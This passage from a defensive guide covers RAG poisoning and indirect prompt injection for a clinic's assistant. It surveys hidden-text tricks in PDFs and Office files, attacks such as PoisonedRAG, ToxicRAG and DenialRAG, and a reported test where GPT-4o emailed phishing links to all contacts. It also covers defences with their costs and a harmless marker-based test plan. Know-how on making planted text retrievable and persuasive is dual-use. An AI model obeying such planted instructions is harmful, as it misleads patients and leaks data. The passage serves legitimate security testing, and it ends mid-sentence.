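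These features are too common in ordinary files for a system to reject every file that has them. Li checked 2,229 ordinary files from public collections. Of the presentations, 71% had speaker notes. Of the Word documents, 56% had footers and 7% had hidden text. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format materially changed a value.

Li also gave crafted files to eight AI products in October 2026. The products repeated the attacker's version in 64% of 400 trials, and each failed on at least one attack. The percentage is rough because the trials reused a small number of documents. The differences between products are more useful. Anthropic's chat assistant failed in 80% of its trials, while its coding agent, Claude Code, failed in only 24%, mostly because the agent unpacked the files and inspected their parts. A clinic therefore can't judge its exposure by the model's name.

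#### PDFs

A PDF stores instructions for drawing characters separately from the information that software uses to recover text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, June 2026) describes 25 ways to make the displayed text differ from the extracted text. Some use the replacement-text feature, which is meant for accessibility, to supply different text from what the page shows. Others hide text, store it in a misleading order, or leave out font information, which forces the extractor to guess the characters.

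Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF programs. Each of the 25 methods worked on at least one of them, and even Adobe Acrobat, the least affected, failed on nine. Six of the programs are text-extraction pipelines of the kind a RAG system might use:

| Pipeline | Methods that worked, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling (text mode) | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
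| LlamaParse | 10 |

A pipeline that failed to return any text didn't count as exposed, so a low count doesn't always mean accurate extraction. For the clinic, such a failure could mean a missing referral letter.

Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026 and found them open to between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods. None of the methods worked on Google's Gemini 3 web chat in files of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect that it used page images for shorter files and switched to text extraction for long ones to save money. A parser test that uses only one-page files would have missed the 21 that worked at 120 pages.

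### Testing the parser with marker sentences

The clinic can adapt Li's method without using any attack text. The test only has to show which text gets through, so the markers can be dull, numbered statements, such as "Marker 3082: the umbrella stand is green".

1. Make a test file in each format the clinic accepts, with one marker in the ordinary body text as a control. If the control doesn't arrive, the file failed at collection and the other results mean nothing.
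2. Put a different marker in every other place where the format can hold text. For PDFs, use a separate file for each method, as Liu and Ming did, so that one parsing failure doesn't wipe out the other results.
3. Open each file in the program staff normally use, save an image of the page, and write down which markers a person can see.
4. Submit the files through the real entry routes. Running the parser by hand isn't enough, because the mailbox and the shared drive may use different parsers.
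5. Export the extracted text before chunking, which could split a marker, and compare it with the images.

The testers should include at least one long PDF with markers on the last page, and at least one scanned letter. Suppose they get these results:

| Place in the file | On the page | In the extracted text | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, body text (control) | Marker | Marker | Match | None needed |
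| Word, footer | Marker | Nothing | Visible text dropped | Fix, because leaflets put dose limits there |
| Word, text formatted as hidden | Nothing | Marker | Hidden text extracted | Remove during parsing |
| Excel, price shown in thousands | 5 | 5,000 | Value changed | Extract the displayed value |
| PowerPoint, speaker notes | Nothing | Marker | Hidden text extracted | Keep, but label as notes |
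| PowerPoint, two boxes side by side | Left, then right | Right, then left | Order changed | Render slides before extraction |
| PDF, white text | Nothing | Marker | Hidden text extracted | Remove during parsing |
| PDF, scanned page | Marker | Nothing | Visible text dropped | Add character recognition |
| Web page, image description | Nothing | Marker | Hidden text extracted | Keep for the clinic's own pages only |
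| Web page, invisible characters | Normal word | Broken word | Text altered | Strip invisible characters |

Someone who knows the documents needs to fill in the last column. Speaker notes may contain the only explanation of a training presentation's slides, so a rule that deletes all hidden content would make the assistant worse.

If a vendor won't disclose which parser it uses, the pattern of results can narrow down the possibilities. Liu and Ming told all 16 programs apart with a four-page test PDF. In a commercial product, later cleaning steps can blur the pattern, so the results are better evidence of how the parser behaves than of which version is running.

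### Cleaning the extracted text

Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky markup from a file. Unicode normalisation converts variant characters to standard ones. It leaves invisible characters such as zero-width spaces in place, so removing them takes an extra step. In January 2026, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested sanitising, and normalisation with that extra step, on 6,200 pages written to resemble social media posts. They used a single web parsing pipeline rather than comparing parsers, with several retrievers and four open models that are now old. These are the shares of queries for which the model followed a planted instruction:

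| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Sanitised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

The two methods stop different attacks, so a system needs both. Neither was very effective against attacks that use screen-reader labels. A marker test directly measures how much hidden text survived the cleaning, which the percentages can't show because they also depend on whether the model followed the hidden instructions.

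Guo and Wei reduced the average to 4.7% by combining both methods and requiring every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage. About half the remaining failures came from visible instructions, which no parsing fix can remove. On 2,350 real web pages, sanitising alone held the attack success rate to 12.0%, but the rate rose to 15.8% when the testers adapted their wording.

Sanitising added only 31 milliseconds to a typical query, and normalisation added 5. With both on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points, and the ranking of search results got slightly worse.

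An average like that can hide serious damage to particular documents. NFKC, the common form of normalisation, turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a platelet count of 150 × 10⁹ per litre becomes 150 × 109. Stripping every invisible character can misspell Persian words, because Persian uses one to separate parts of a word. NFKC also leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, so lookalike letters need a separate check. The clinic should run a few dozen genuine lab reports and foreign-language letters through the cleaner and compare the text before and after.

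### Comparing the text with the page

A more general defence is to render each page as an image, extract the visible text with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare it with the parser's output. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker hid the text.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that detects hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages. It found them in all 113 real documents that contained them, 65 of which were CVs. It raised only three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, but took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

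The tool avoids false alarms partly by comparing only passages that resemble a short list of known instructions. Murray found many of the real documents by searching for similar phrases, so the list was likely to match them. A hidden sentence giving the wrong drug dose resembles nothing on the list, so the tool would probably ignore it. To catch it, the clinic would need to compare all the text, which would produce more false alarms.

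Rendering every PDF and running OCR on it is slow. On academic papers, Liu and Ming measured over 20 seconds per PDF, compared with under 0.3 seconds for their own scanner, which inspects the file's structure for features that can cause a divergence. For 5,000 PDFs of that length, rendering and OCR would take nearly 28 hours and the scanner at most 25 minutes.

The scanner's rules detected all 25 methods, but Liu and Ming wrote the rules for those methods. The scanner missed two of seven samples from another toolkit, one using metadata and the other invisible characters. Its false alarms also depend on where the files come from. A high-confidence font warning appeared in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, compared with 0.24% of 5,000 ordinary web PDFs. The researchers checked 30 of the flagged papers by hand, and all were harmless.

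The clinic could therefore scan every PDF and render only those that trigger a warning. At most 2.7% of the web PDFs triggered any rule. At that rate, the clinic would need to render about 135 of its 5,000 files, which would take 45 minutes.

For Office files, Li's tool Prism uses the rules of the file format to work out what a reader would see, which takes about half a millisecond per document. Text boxes and slides still have to be rendered, so about 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations need a further step that takes around 12 seconds. Prism recovered the visible text in every attack Li tried, including 28 additional files, and wrongly flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. The rule-based step doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts, and it failed to catch a line in half-point type.

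OCR also makes mistakes, and *OCR Hinders RAG* warns that corpora built with it inevitably contain them. A clinic that replaced its parser with OCR might exclude hidden text but record a 2.5 mg dose as 25 mg. It could avoid adding such errors to the corpus by using OCR only to check the parser and having a person review any disagreements.

### Detecting hidden instructions before the evidence disappears

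An ordinary prompt-injection filter works on extracted text, which no longer includes the colour, size or position that made a sentence invisible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, July 2026) measures how much this matters, using 29,322 generated one-page PDFs, 9,774 of them with hidden instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian confirmed that the hidden text could be extracted from the raw file and also used the parsers pdfplumber and pypdf in their checks, but the study compares detectors rather than parsers.

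Prompt Guard, working only on extracted text, found about 25% of the poisoned files in the test set. A detector that combined the text with the PDF's structure found 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

At that false-alarm rate, if 10 of the clinic's 5,000 documents were poisoned and the detector found them all, it would also flag about 200 harmless ones, so only one alert in 21 would be real. The detector also did worse than chance at telling poisoned files from matched harmless ones when the message was spread across the first letters of lines or words. Real correspondence varies much more than generated one-page PDFs, so the clinic should expect different figures.

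The study also found that a simple word-counting model got a perfect score, partly by recognising phrases left over from the program that made the poisoned files. If every planted file at the clinic contains the word "marker", a filter may learn to block that word. The testers should therefore edit some harmless files in the same way and check that the filter lets them through.

### Quarantine and provenance labels

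The defences described so far check for hidden content. A poisoned document can also contain a false statement in ordinary visible text, which every parser will extract correctly. To stop this kind of attack, the clinic has to control which documents enter the corpus.

A quarantine holds back new documents until they pass a check. Xu and colleagues compared four policies on 600 newsgroup posts, with an overloaded checking system and a few poisoned documents arriving during the run. With no check, a typical run had 49 poisoned retrievals. Checking documents but leaving them searchable in the meantime reduced this to 34. Hiding any document whose check hadn't finished within a second reduced it to 7, and checking every document before making it searchable reduced it to zero.

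The strictest policy delayed genuine documents by 6.3 seconds. The one-second limit made them available almost at once, but then hid all of them until their checks finished, typically for about five seconds. A clinic can wait six seconds, so it should check documents before making them searchable. But if a person does the checking and works only on weekdays, a drug recall notice that arrives on Friday evening won't be searchable until Monday. Urgent notices need a named reviewer who can release them sooner.

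These results assume a check that never makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tested a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents of the type it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 of another type. It also rejected 65 of 320 genuine documents. Poisoned documents that passed the check stayed searchable. The clinic should plant several kinds of poisoned document, because a quarantine that stops one kind may stop almost none of another.

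Provenance labels record where each chunk came from, who supplied it and which version it is. A system can use them to admit only approved files. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a list of approved file fingerprints was the most effective defence and blocked every poisoned chunk. Some attacks still succeeded because the list didn't cover the descriptions that the system generated from each document during indexing. If the clinic's system generates summaries of its documents, testers should search those for markers too.

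An approved list offers no way to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine update, and clinic staff most need updates to treatment guidance. It also doesn't stop an insider who is allowed to approve files. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test of a system called RAGShield in which an insider with valid credentials succeeded as often as with no defence.

Labels still help with the clean-up. In Xu and colleagues' tests, removing everything from a compromised source eliminated all the poison, but the collateral removal of clean content was about 83%. Removing only the affected batch reduced that to 43%, and removing individual documents reduced it to zero. Removing individual documents works only if the clinic knows exactly which ones are bad.

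A system can also rank untrusted sources lower, but a careless test can make this defense look better than it is. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), on poisoned memory in AI agents, points out that if only the poisoned items carry the "untrusted" label, the label identifies poison perfectly. At the clinic, genuine and forged referral letters arrive from outside through the same mailbox, so the testers should give both the same label and count how many genuine letters drop out of the search results along with the forged ones.

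## How a planted document is retrieved and changes the answer

A poisoned document does harm only when the retriever returns it for a user's question and its text leads the model to the answer the attacker wants. Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia designed PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, to meet both conditions. Each document has a part that resembles the question, so that the retriever finds it, and a part that supports the false answer.

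Getting a planted document retrieved doesn't guarantee that it will change the answer. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG and SentAttack, an attack that concentrates on retrieval, using Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. SentAttack produced the false answer for 17% of the questions, and PoisonedRAG for 93%.

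### Scoring the two conditions separately

The attack success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula holds only if the system never gives the false answer without the document, so testers should ask every question before planting anything and drop any that already get the false answer.

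Suppose the clinic's South branch is closed on Saturdays. The testers put a notice on the staging copy's shared drive announcing that South opens from 9 to 1 on Saturdays. This makes a good test fact because it is harmless, easy to spot in a reply, and about something the model is unlikely to have learned in training. They ask about Saturday opening in 50 different ways and check the log. Later they change both the search settings and the model, and repeat the test:

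| System | Notice in the top-k | False hours when the notice was there | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20% |
| After the change | 12 of 50 (24%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 20% |

The change leaves the overall rate the same but alters the risks. Before it, the clinic relied on the model to reject the planted notice, and a model that accepted the notice more often could have raised the rate to 80%. After it, the clinic relies on the search not to retrieve the notice, and an attacker could do just as much damage by wording the notice more like patients' questions.

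Different parts of the system tend to control whether it retrieves planted text and whether the attack then succeeds. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings. The retriever, the dataset and the number of passages had the strongest effects on retrieval. The answering model and the mix of clean and poisoned databases had a major effect on success after retrieval.

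If the retriever rarely returns the notice, the testers can insert it into saved prompts to test how the model handles it. They should report that result separately because it assumes the notice has been retrieved. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models prompts that already contained a pair of planted documents. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. In a separate test of retrieval, ordinary vector search returned both documents for only 19 of 50 attacks, so quoting 14 of 15 as the risk to a whole system would exaggerate it.

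The testers should also ask questions that the notice isn't meant to affect. In Thornton's tests on a sample of Wikipedia articles, the search always returned planted documents for their target questions, but it also returned them for over 90% of the harmless questions. A document that appears in so many searches is easier to detect, but it can also mislead more people before anyone detects it.

### False answers, bias, refusals and disclosure

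Attackers don't all want a false answer, and the testers need a different definition of success for each aim:

| Aim | Planted document at the clinic | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Notice with wrong Saturday hours | The reply gives those hours as fact |
| Biased answer | Leaflet that favours one physiotherapy practice | The reply favours that practice more than it did before |
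| Refusal | Text that makes the assistant say it doesn't know | The assistant refuses a question it used to answer |
| Disclosure | Letter with instructions to add details from another record | The reply or an outgoing message contains those details |

Bias is the hardest to score because no particular phrase proves it. A person can compare replies from the clean and poisoned copies without knowing which is which, and judge how strongly each favours the practice. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) left out two opinion-manipulation attacks because their results depended heavily on the topic.

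A successful refusal attack can look like good behaviour, since a cautious assistant also says "I don't know". The testers can tell the difference only by asking the same question on a clean copy. Some refusal attacks work on any question that contains a chosen word. At the clinic, that could be a doctor's name, so the testers would need to ask several unrelated questions about the same doctor.

The assistant replies to the person who asked, who is usually not the person who wrote the letter. In that case, the attacker also needs a way to get the data out, such as an email the assistant can send or a link the user might click. Testers should log whether the retriever returned the letter, whether the model followed the instructions in it, and whether the data left the system.

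### PoisonedRAG and the thirteen-method benchmark

According to Thornton, PoisonedRAG originally succeeded about 90% of the time on standard question sets. Its usual version plants five documents for each target question, which the attacker has to know in advance.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared it with twelve other attacks under common settings. They used 100 target questions per dataset for each type of attack, retrieved five passages with the Contriever retriever, and had GPT-4o-mini write the answers. They reported retrieval as an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that were retrieved. With five planted passages and five retrieved passages, F1 equals the share of retrieved passages that were planted.

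They then repeated the attacks after adding 5 or 30 texts with the correct answer for each question. These are some of the results on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Aim | Places taken | Success | Success, 5 correct texts added | Success, 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | False answer | 96% | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection | False answer | 91% | 94% | 16% | 8% |
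| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 95% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | Refusal | 75% | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | 100% | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| Phantom | Refusal on a trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PoisonedRAG's documents took nearly every place in the retrieved results, but the attack still failed on more than a third of the questions because the documents weren't convincing enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues attributed much of this failure to the model that wrote the documents. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the writer and kept the same answering model, the success rate rose from 62% to 84%. They couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly because it used PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

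A clinic that uses a cheap model to write its planted documents may therefore underestimate its risk, and would save little money. Zhang and colleagues estimated that PoisonedRAG would cost about $10 per dataset with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1.

The Phantom attack had a 0% success rate when the system used cosine similarity, because the system didn't retrieve the planted documents. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, which doesn't correct for the length of the embeddings, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model was good at resisting the attack.

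The two right-hand columns suggest a simple defence, adding more documents with the correct answer. They probably overstate its effect, because each added text began with the exact target question and was therefore very easy to retrieve. The clinic could get part of the benefit from a page of common questions in patients' own words, including one about Saturdays. But it can't anticipate every question, and CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated, still succeeded half the time against five correct texts.

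### One planted document

Planting five documents per question is often unrealistic. Someone who gets one letter into the referral mailbox may not get another chance, and five similar letters might make a receptionist suspicious. Recent attacks therefore use a single document, which makes its persuasiveness more important.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, wrote each document as a news update. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes an invented event that supposedly changed it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. They compared this with four earlier methods, also limited to one document per question. The table shows their results with Llama-3-8B on MS-MARCO, a collection of Bing searches:

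| Attack | Planted document in the top 5 | Success | Success divided by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% | 42% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 83% | 28% | 34% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 83% | 58% | 70% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53% | 69% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 94% |

ToxicRAG had the lowest retrieval rate and the highest success rate. The last column estimates how often a document worked once the system had retrieved it. The true figures could be higher, because Lu and colleagues also counted retrievals of documents meant for other questions.

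Across three datasets and four small models, ToxicRAG succeeded on 61–91% of the questions. The highest rates came from Natural Questions, where the index held only 115–127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so retrieving a planted passage was almost certain. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, the range was 61–63%. Each result comes from a single run, and the attacks may not all have faced the same questions, so small differences between attacks mean little.

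#### When the document denies the correct answer

*DenialRAG* (August 2026) tests planted documents of at most 100 words that name the correct answer and explain it away as a common mistake. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points on average. Moving it to the end of the document also weakened the attack.

The researchers tried five attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system answered correctly beforehand. These are some of the success rates on Natural Questions:

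| Answering model | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | Direct injection | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 77% | 50% | 87% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% | 86% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 82% | 92% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 76% | 54% | 38% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 60% | 34% | 48% | 49% |

The best attack depends on the model, as with extraction. A clinic that tested only DenialRAG's method on GPT-5.5 would have measured a 44% success rate and missed an attack that works on 76% of the questions. Newer models weren't always safer, since direct injection worked better on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o-mini.

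Some of these percentages may be too high, because the scoring program counted any reply that contained the false answer. "An undated notice mentions Saturday opening, but South is closed on Saturdays" would count as a successful attack, although it is about the best reply the clinic could hope for. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule: a model judged whether the reply supported the false answer and not the correct one. The clinic should do the same, and should count replies that present both answers without choosing between them separately, because a patient who gets one might still turn up on Saturday.

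### Instructions hidden in a document

A false notice gives the model bad evidence. In an indirect prompt injection, the document contains instructions instead. If the model follows them, it may give a false answer or use its tools in a way that lets an attacker steal other data.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without direct interaction with the user.

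#### Most earlier tests assumed retrieval

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues pointed out that most tests of indirect injection had not checked whether an ordinary question would retrieve the malicious text. Some put the instructions in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Others used a corpus with only one malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special words. These tests measure only how a model responds to hostile instructions once they are in its context.

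Chang and colleagues planted instructions in 11 public collections, writing one text for each of 100 ordinary questions in each collection. With nothing added to aid retrieval, the planted text never appeared in the top five search results. This isn't surprising, because a command to ignore other information doesn't resemble a question about finance or medicine. Starting the text with the user's question helped, but it raised retrieval to only about 20% on one collection of long arguments.

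An automated search for a better opening found five to ten words or word fragments that made retrieval nearly certain on seven of the collections. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model. The attacker needed access to that model but didn't need to see the corpus.

The attack worked as well on a collection of 5.4 million documents as on one of 36,000, but it was harder when several genuine documents closely matched the question. The clinic's most exposed topics are therefore likely to be those with only one or two relevant pages, and its testers should plant documents on these topics as well as on popular ones.

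An opening designed for one embedding model often failed on another, with a retrieval rate of 10% in one case. Chang and colleagues didn't test rerankers or searches that combine keywords with embeddings, either of which might remove the planted text.

#### What happened once the search found the email

The same researchers then gave GPT-4o access to a real person's emails from the Enron collection. The assistant could search the emails, send messages, look up contacts and run code. For each of ten ordinary questions, they planted one malicious email. They also ran the usual kind of test, with the instructions placed directly in the model's prompt:

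| Attacker's goal | Success, instructions placed in the prompt | Success, planted email found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Force a fixed answer | 4% | 16% |
| Add a phishing link to an email | 77% | 84% |
| Email a phishing link to every contact | 100% | 98% |
| Run code that steals login keys, single agent | 2% | 2% |
| Run code that steals login keys, team of agents | 58% | 80% |

For the right-hand column, Chang and colleagues combined an optimised opening with the user's question. The search returned the email 98–100% of the time, but success ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the goal, so a tester who tried only one goal could have reached almost any conclusion about this system.

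The last two rows are for the same model. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code in the team received only a request from a trusted agent, and not the email that prompted it. With ten questions and large variation between runs, the difference between 58% and 80% is less certain than the increase from 2%.

The assistant also often rewrote the user's question before searching. In the phishing-link test, this helped reduce the retrieval rate to 56% for emails that relied on repeating the original question. The clinic should therefore log the query sent to the retriever. Otherwise, a tester may spend hours matching a document to words the retriever never receives.

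The clinic can test disclosure without a dangerous payload. The testers plant a referral letter that tells the assistant to include a fictional patient's number from another record. A North receptionist then asks ordinary questions about the letter's subject. If the number appears in the answer, the model followed the letter's instruction. The testers can then check whether the number could have left the clinic, without actually sending it anywhere.

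### Defences on the retrieved text

To defend against a poisoned document that is already in the prompt or about to enter it, developers have tried filtering out odd-looking passages, comparing passages with each other or with what the model learned in training, and having the model answer from each passage separately. Most of these methods reduce some attacks, but the published results depend heavily on how many documents the attacker planted and what the questions were about.

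#### Filtering odd passages

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and removes passages that score too high. It might catch a string of random-looking words, but a fluent notice about Saturday hours would score low. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, perplexity filtering reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 60%. A filter for unusually long embeddings reduced it to 61%.

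An attacker can get the odd-looking openings from Chang and colleagues' attack past a perplexity filter by repeating the malicious text several times. The repetition made the text score as less surprising than the genuine documents. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the malicious text's retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and the effect disappeared when the attacker prepared for several wordings. Similarly, Thornton found that adding keyword search to vector search stopped all 50 of the original attacks, but redesigned ones succeeded 20–44% of the time.

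#### Comparing and isolating passages

TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes suspicious clusters, and then has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training. Astute RAG has the model write out relevant information from its training and reconcile it with the passages. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages support its answer. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and combines them, so one bad passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others.

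Zhang and colleagues tested these defences against PoisonedRAG with five planted documents per question. The *DenialRAG* study used one. Both used Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages:

| Defence | Attack success, five planted documents | Attack success, one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 49% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 48% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 21% |
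| Astute RAG | 58% | 21% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 13% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 43% |

TrustRAG is the best defence against five planted documents and nearly the worst against one. This is probably because five documents written for the same question resemble each other and form a cluster that TrustRAG can detect, while a single document has no near-copies to cluster with. The two studies also differed in other ways, including how they scored replies, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A clinic that tested TrustRAG only with five planted notices would greatly overestimate its protection against an attacker who plants one.

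RobustRAG, by contrast, works when most passages are clean, but has few clean passages to draw on once the attacker controls the majority. Even one false notice can undermine the defence if only one genuine page gives the Saturday hours, because the vote is then tied.

#### What the defences cost

TrustRAG's 5% came with a loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that it often removed all five retrieved passages, including when every one was clean. In many settings, its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than that of an undefended system that wasn't under attack.

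ShieldRAG, from November 2026, tries to keep more of the useful evidence. It works in these steps:

1. It removes passages that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many.
2. The model writes a candidate answer from each remaining passage.
3. The system searches again using the question and each candidate, leaving out the passages it has already used.
4. The model discards unsupported claims from the new passages and combines the rest with its own knowledge to write the final answer.

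Wei and colleagues tested it against a mixture of three attacks, so the planted documents didn't all look alike. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions:

| Defence | Correct, nothing planted | Correct, five planted | Attack success, five planted | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 30% | 64% | 1.0× |
| InstructRAG | 26% | 9% | 50% | 2.0× |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 29% | 58% | 3.4× |
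| Astute RAG | 80% | 64% | 20% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 68% | 13% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 77% | 5% | 4.9× |

ShieldRAG did best on accuracy and safety, but it needed nine model calls per question and almost five times the run time. Testers should always report accuracy alongside attack success. For example, with one planted document, InstructRAG cut the attack's success from 22% to 12%, but it also answered only 12% of the questions correctly.

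ShieldRAG's protection also weakened against an attacker who knew its word-overlap limits. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, up to ten rewrites per question raised the attack's success from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. Wei and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could see the final answers and adjust the documents accordingly, as anyone with access to the clinic's website could.

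#### The questions were too easy for the model

The best-performing defences all use the model's own knowledge, and the test questions were about public facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions set correctly without any documents and 79% with clean documents. It hardly needed retrieval, so a defence could do well by having the model rely on its own knowledge.

The model has no such memory of the clinic's opening hours, its fees or a patient's next appointment. Organisations build RAG systems largely for this kind of information, so these defences may protect them much less than benchmark results suggest. When Wei and colleagues removed the step that explicitly prompts the model for its stored knowledge, ShieldRAG's attack success rate rose from 5% to 14%. Even that test used public questions, and the model could still draw on its memory while writing the answer.

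ShieldRAG also has a problem with local facts. If only one genuine page gives South's hours, the system may use that page for a candidate answer and then exclude it from the second search. The final answer would then rely on passages that don't contain the right hours. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough clean evidence in the corpus.

The clinic should therefore test any defence with its own facts, once with a single planted document and once with several. It should also ask the same questions with nothing planted, to see how many correct answers the defence prevents. For a few important facts, a simpler solution may work better. For example, the assistant could take opening hours only from a page that the practice manager controls.

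#### Limiting links and tools

None of these defences reliably stops a model from obeying a planted instruction, so the clinic should also limit what its assistant is able to do. In almost every run of Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o emailed a phishing link to every contact. An assistant that can't send email can't do this, whatever instruction it retrieves. The clinic's assistant only has to look things up, so it doesn't need to send email or run code.

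If receptionists want the system to draft emails, a person could check the recipient, text and any links before sending them. The system could also display only links to the clinic's own pages, since the address of an outside link can carry patient data to whoever runs the site. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a planted letter can contradict a rule in the prompt and the model may follow the letter.

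The testers can check the limits by writing the model's reply themselves. They feed the system a reply that would send a planted record to a test address or display an outside link, and see whether the software blocks it. This works even if the current model refuses every planted instruction, so the clinic learns whether the limits would hold with a model that followed more of them. The limits don't block the false Saturday hours, because an answer can give those hours without using a tool or link, and a patient who relies on them could arrive when the clinic is closed.

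## What chunking and retrieval settings do to both tests

So far the planted Saturday notice has fit in one chunk. A longer document may be split across chunks, and a split in the wrong place can ruin an attack. Splits also affect how much of a patient's record one question can retrieve, so chunk size and retrieval settings matter for both tests.

### How a chunk boundary weakens planted text

Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that resembles the question from the part that supports the false answer. Suppose a long newsletter raises the question of Saturday opening at the end of one chunk and gives the false hours at the start of the next. The second chunk matches the question poorly, so the retriever may return only the first, which doesn't contain the false hours.

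How often this happens depends mainly on length. Suppose the chunker cuts every L tokens, and a planted passage of p tokens is equally likely to start anywhere. If p is no larger than L, the chance that the passage stays in one piece is

(L − p + 1) / L

If neighbouring chunks share o tokens, a new chunk starts every L − o tokens, so the denominator becomes L − o. The result can't exceed 100%.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, report that the passages in their own attack average 31 words and those of AuthChain, an earlier attack, average 115. That is roughly 40 and 150 tokens, which gives these chances of staying whole:

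| Chunk size | 40 tokens, no overlap | 40 tokens, 20% overlap | 150 tokens, no overlap | 150 tokens, 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 70% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 tokens | 85% | 100% | 42% | 52% |
| 512 tokens | 92% | 100% | 71% | 89% |

Overlap therefore helps keep both planted and genuine text intact. A chunker that cuts at paragraph breaks would probably leave more passages intact than the table suggests.

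Larger chunks don't always help the attacker. One false sentence among 500 tokens about parking has little effect on the chunk's embedding. Hu and colleagues found that their short passages worked slightly less well as chunks grew, while some older attacks worked better.

Splitting documents and rewording questions can also weaken an attack after retrieval. The same team built a version of their attack that wasn't prepared for either. The retriever still returned its passages 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the full version, but the success rate with Llama-3-8B fell from 88% to 59%. Assuming the attack succeeded only when its passages were retrieved, a retrieved passage worked about 65% of the time instead of 88%. A tester who logs only whether part of the planted document was retrieved would miss most of the drop in success.

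### What happened to the published attacks

In June 2026, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three existing attacks and one of their own on two kinds of system. The simple system had only a retriever and a language model. The fuller one also split documents into chunks and reranked the results. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o:

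| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP, written to survive chunking | 92.8% | 92.2% |

With nothing planted, the fuller system answered 45.1% of the questions correctly and the simple one 46.2%, so the fuller system wasn't simply worse at finding documents.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Nie and colleagues define a signal retention rate:

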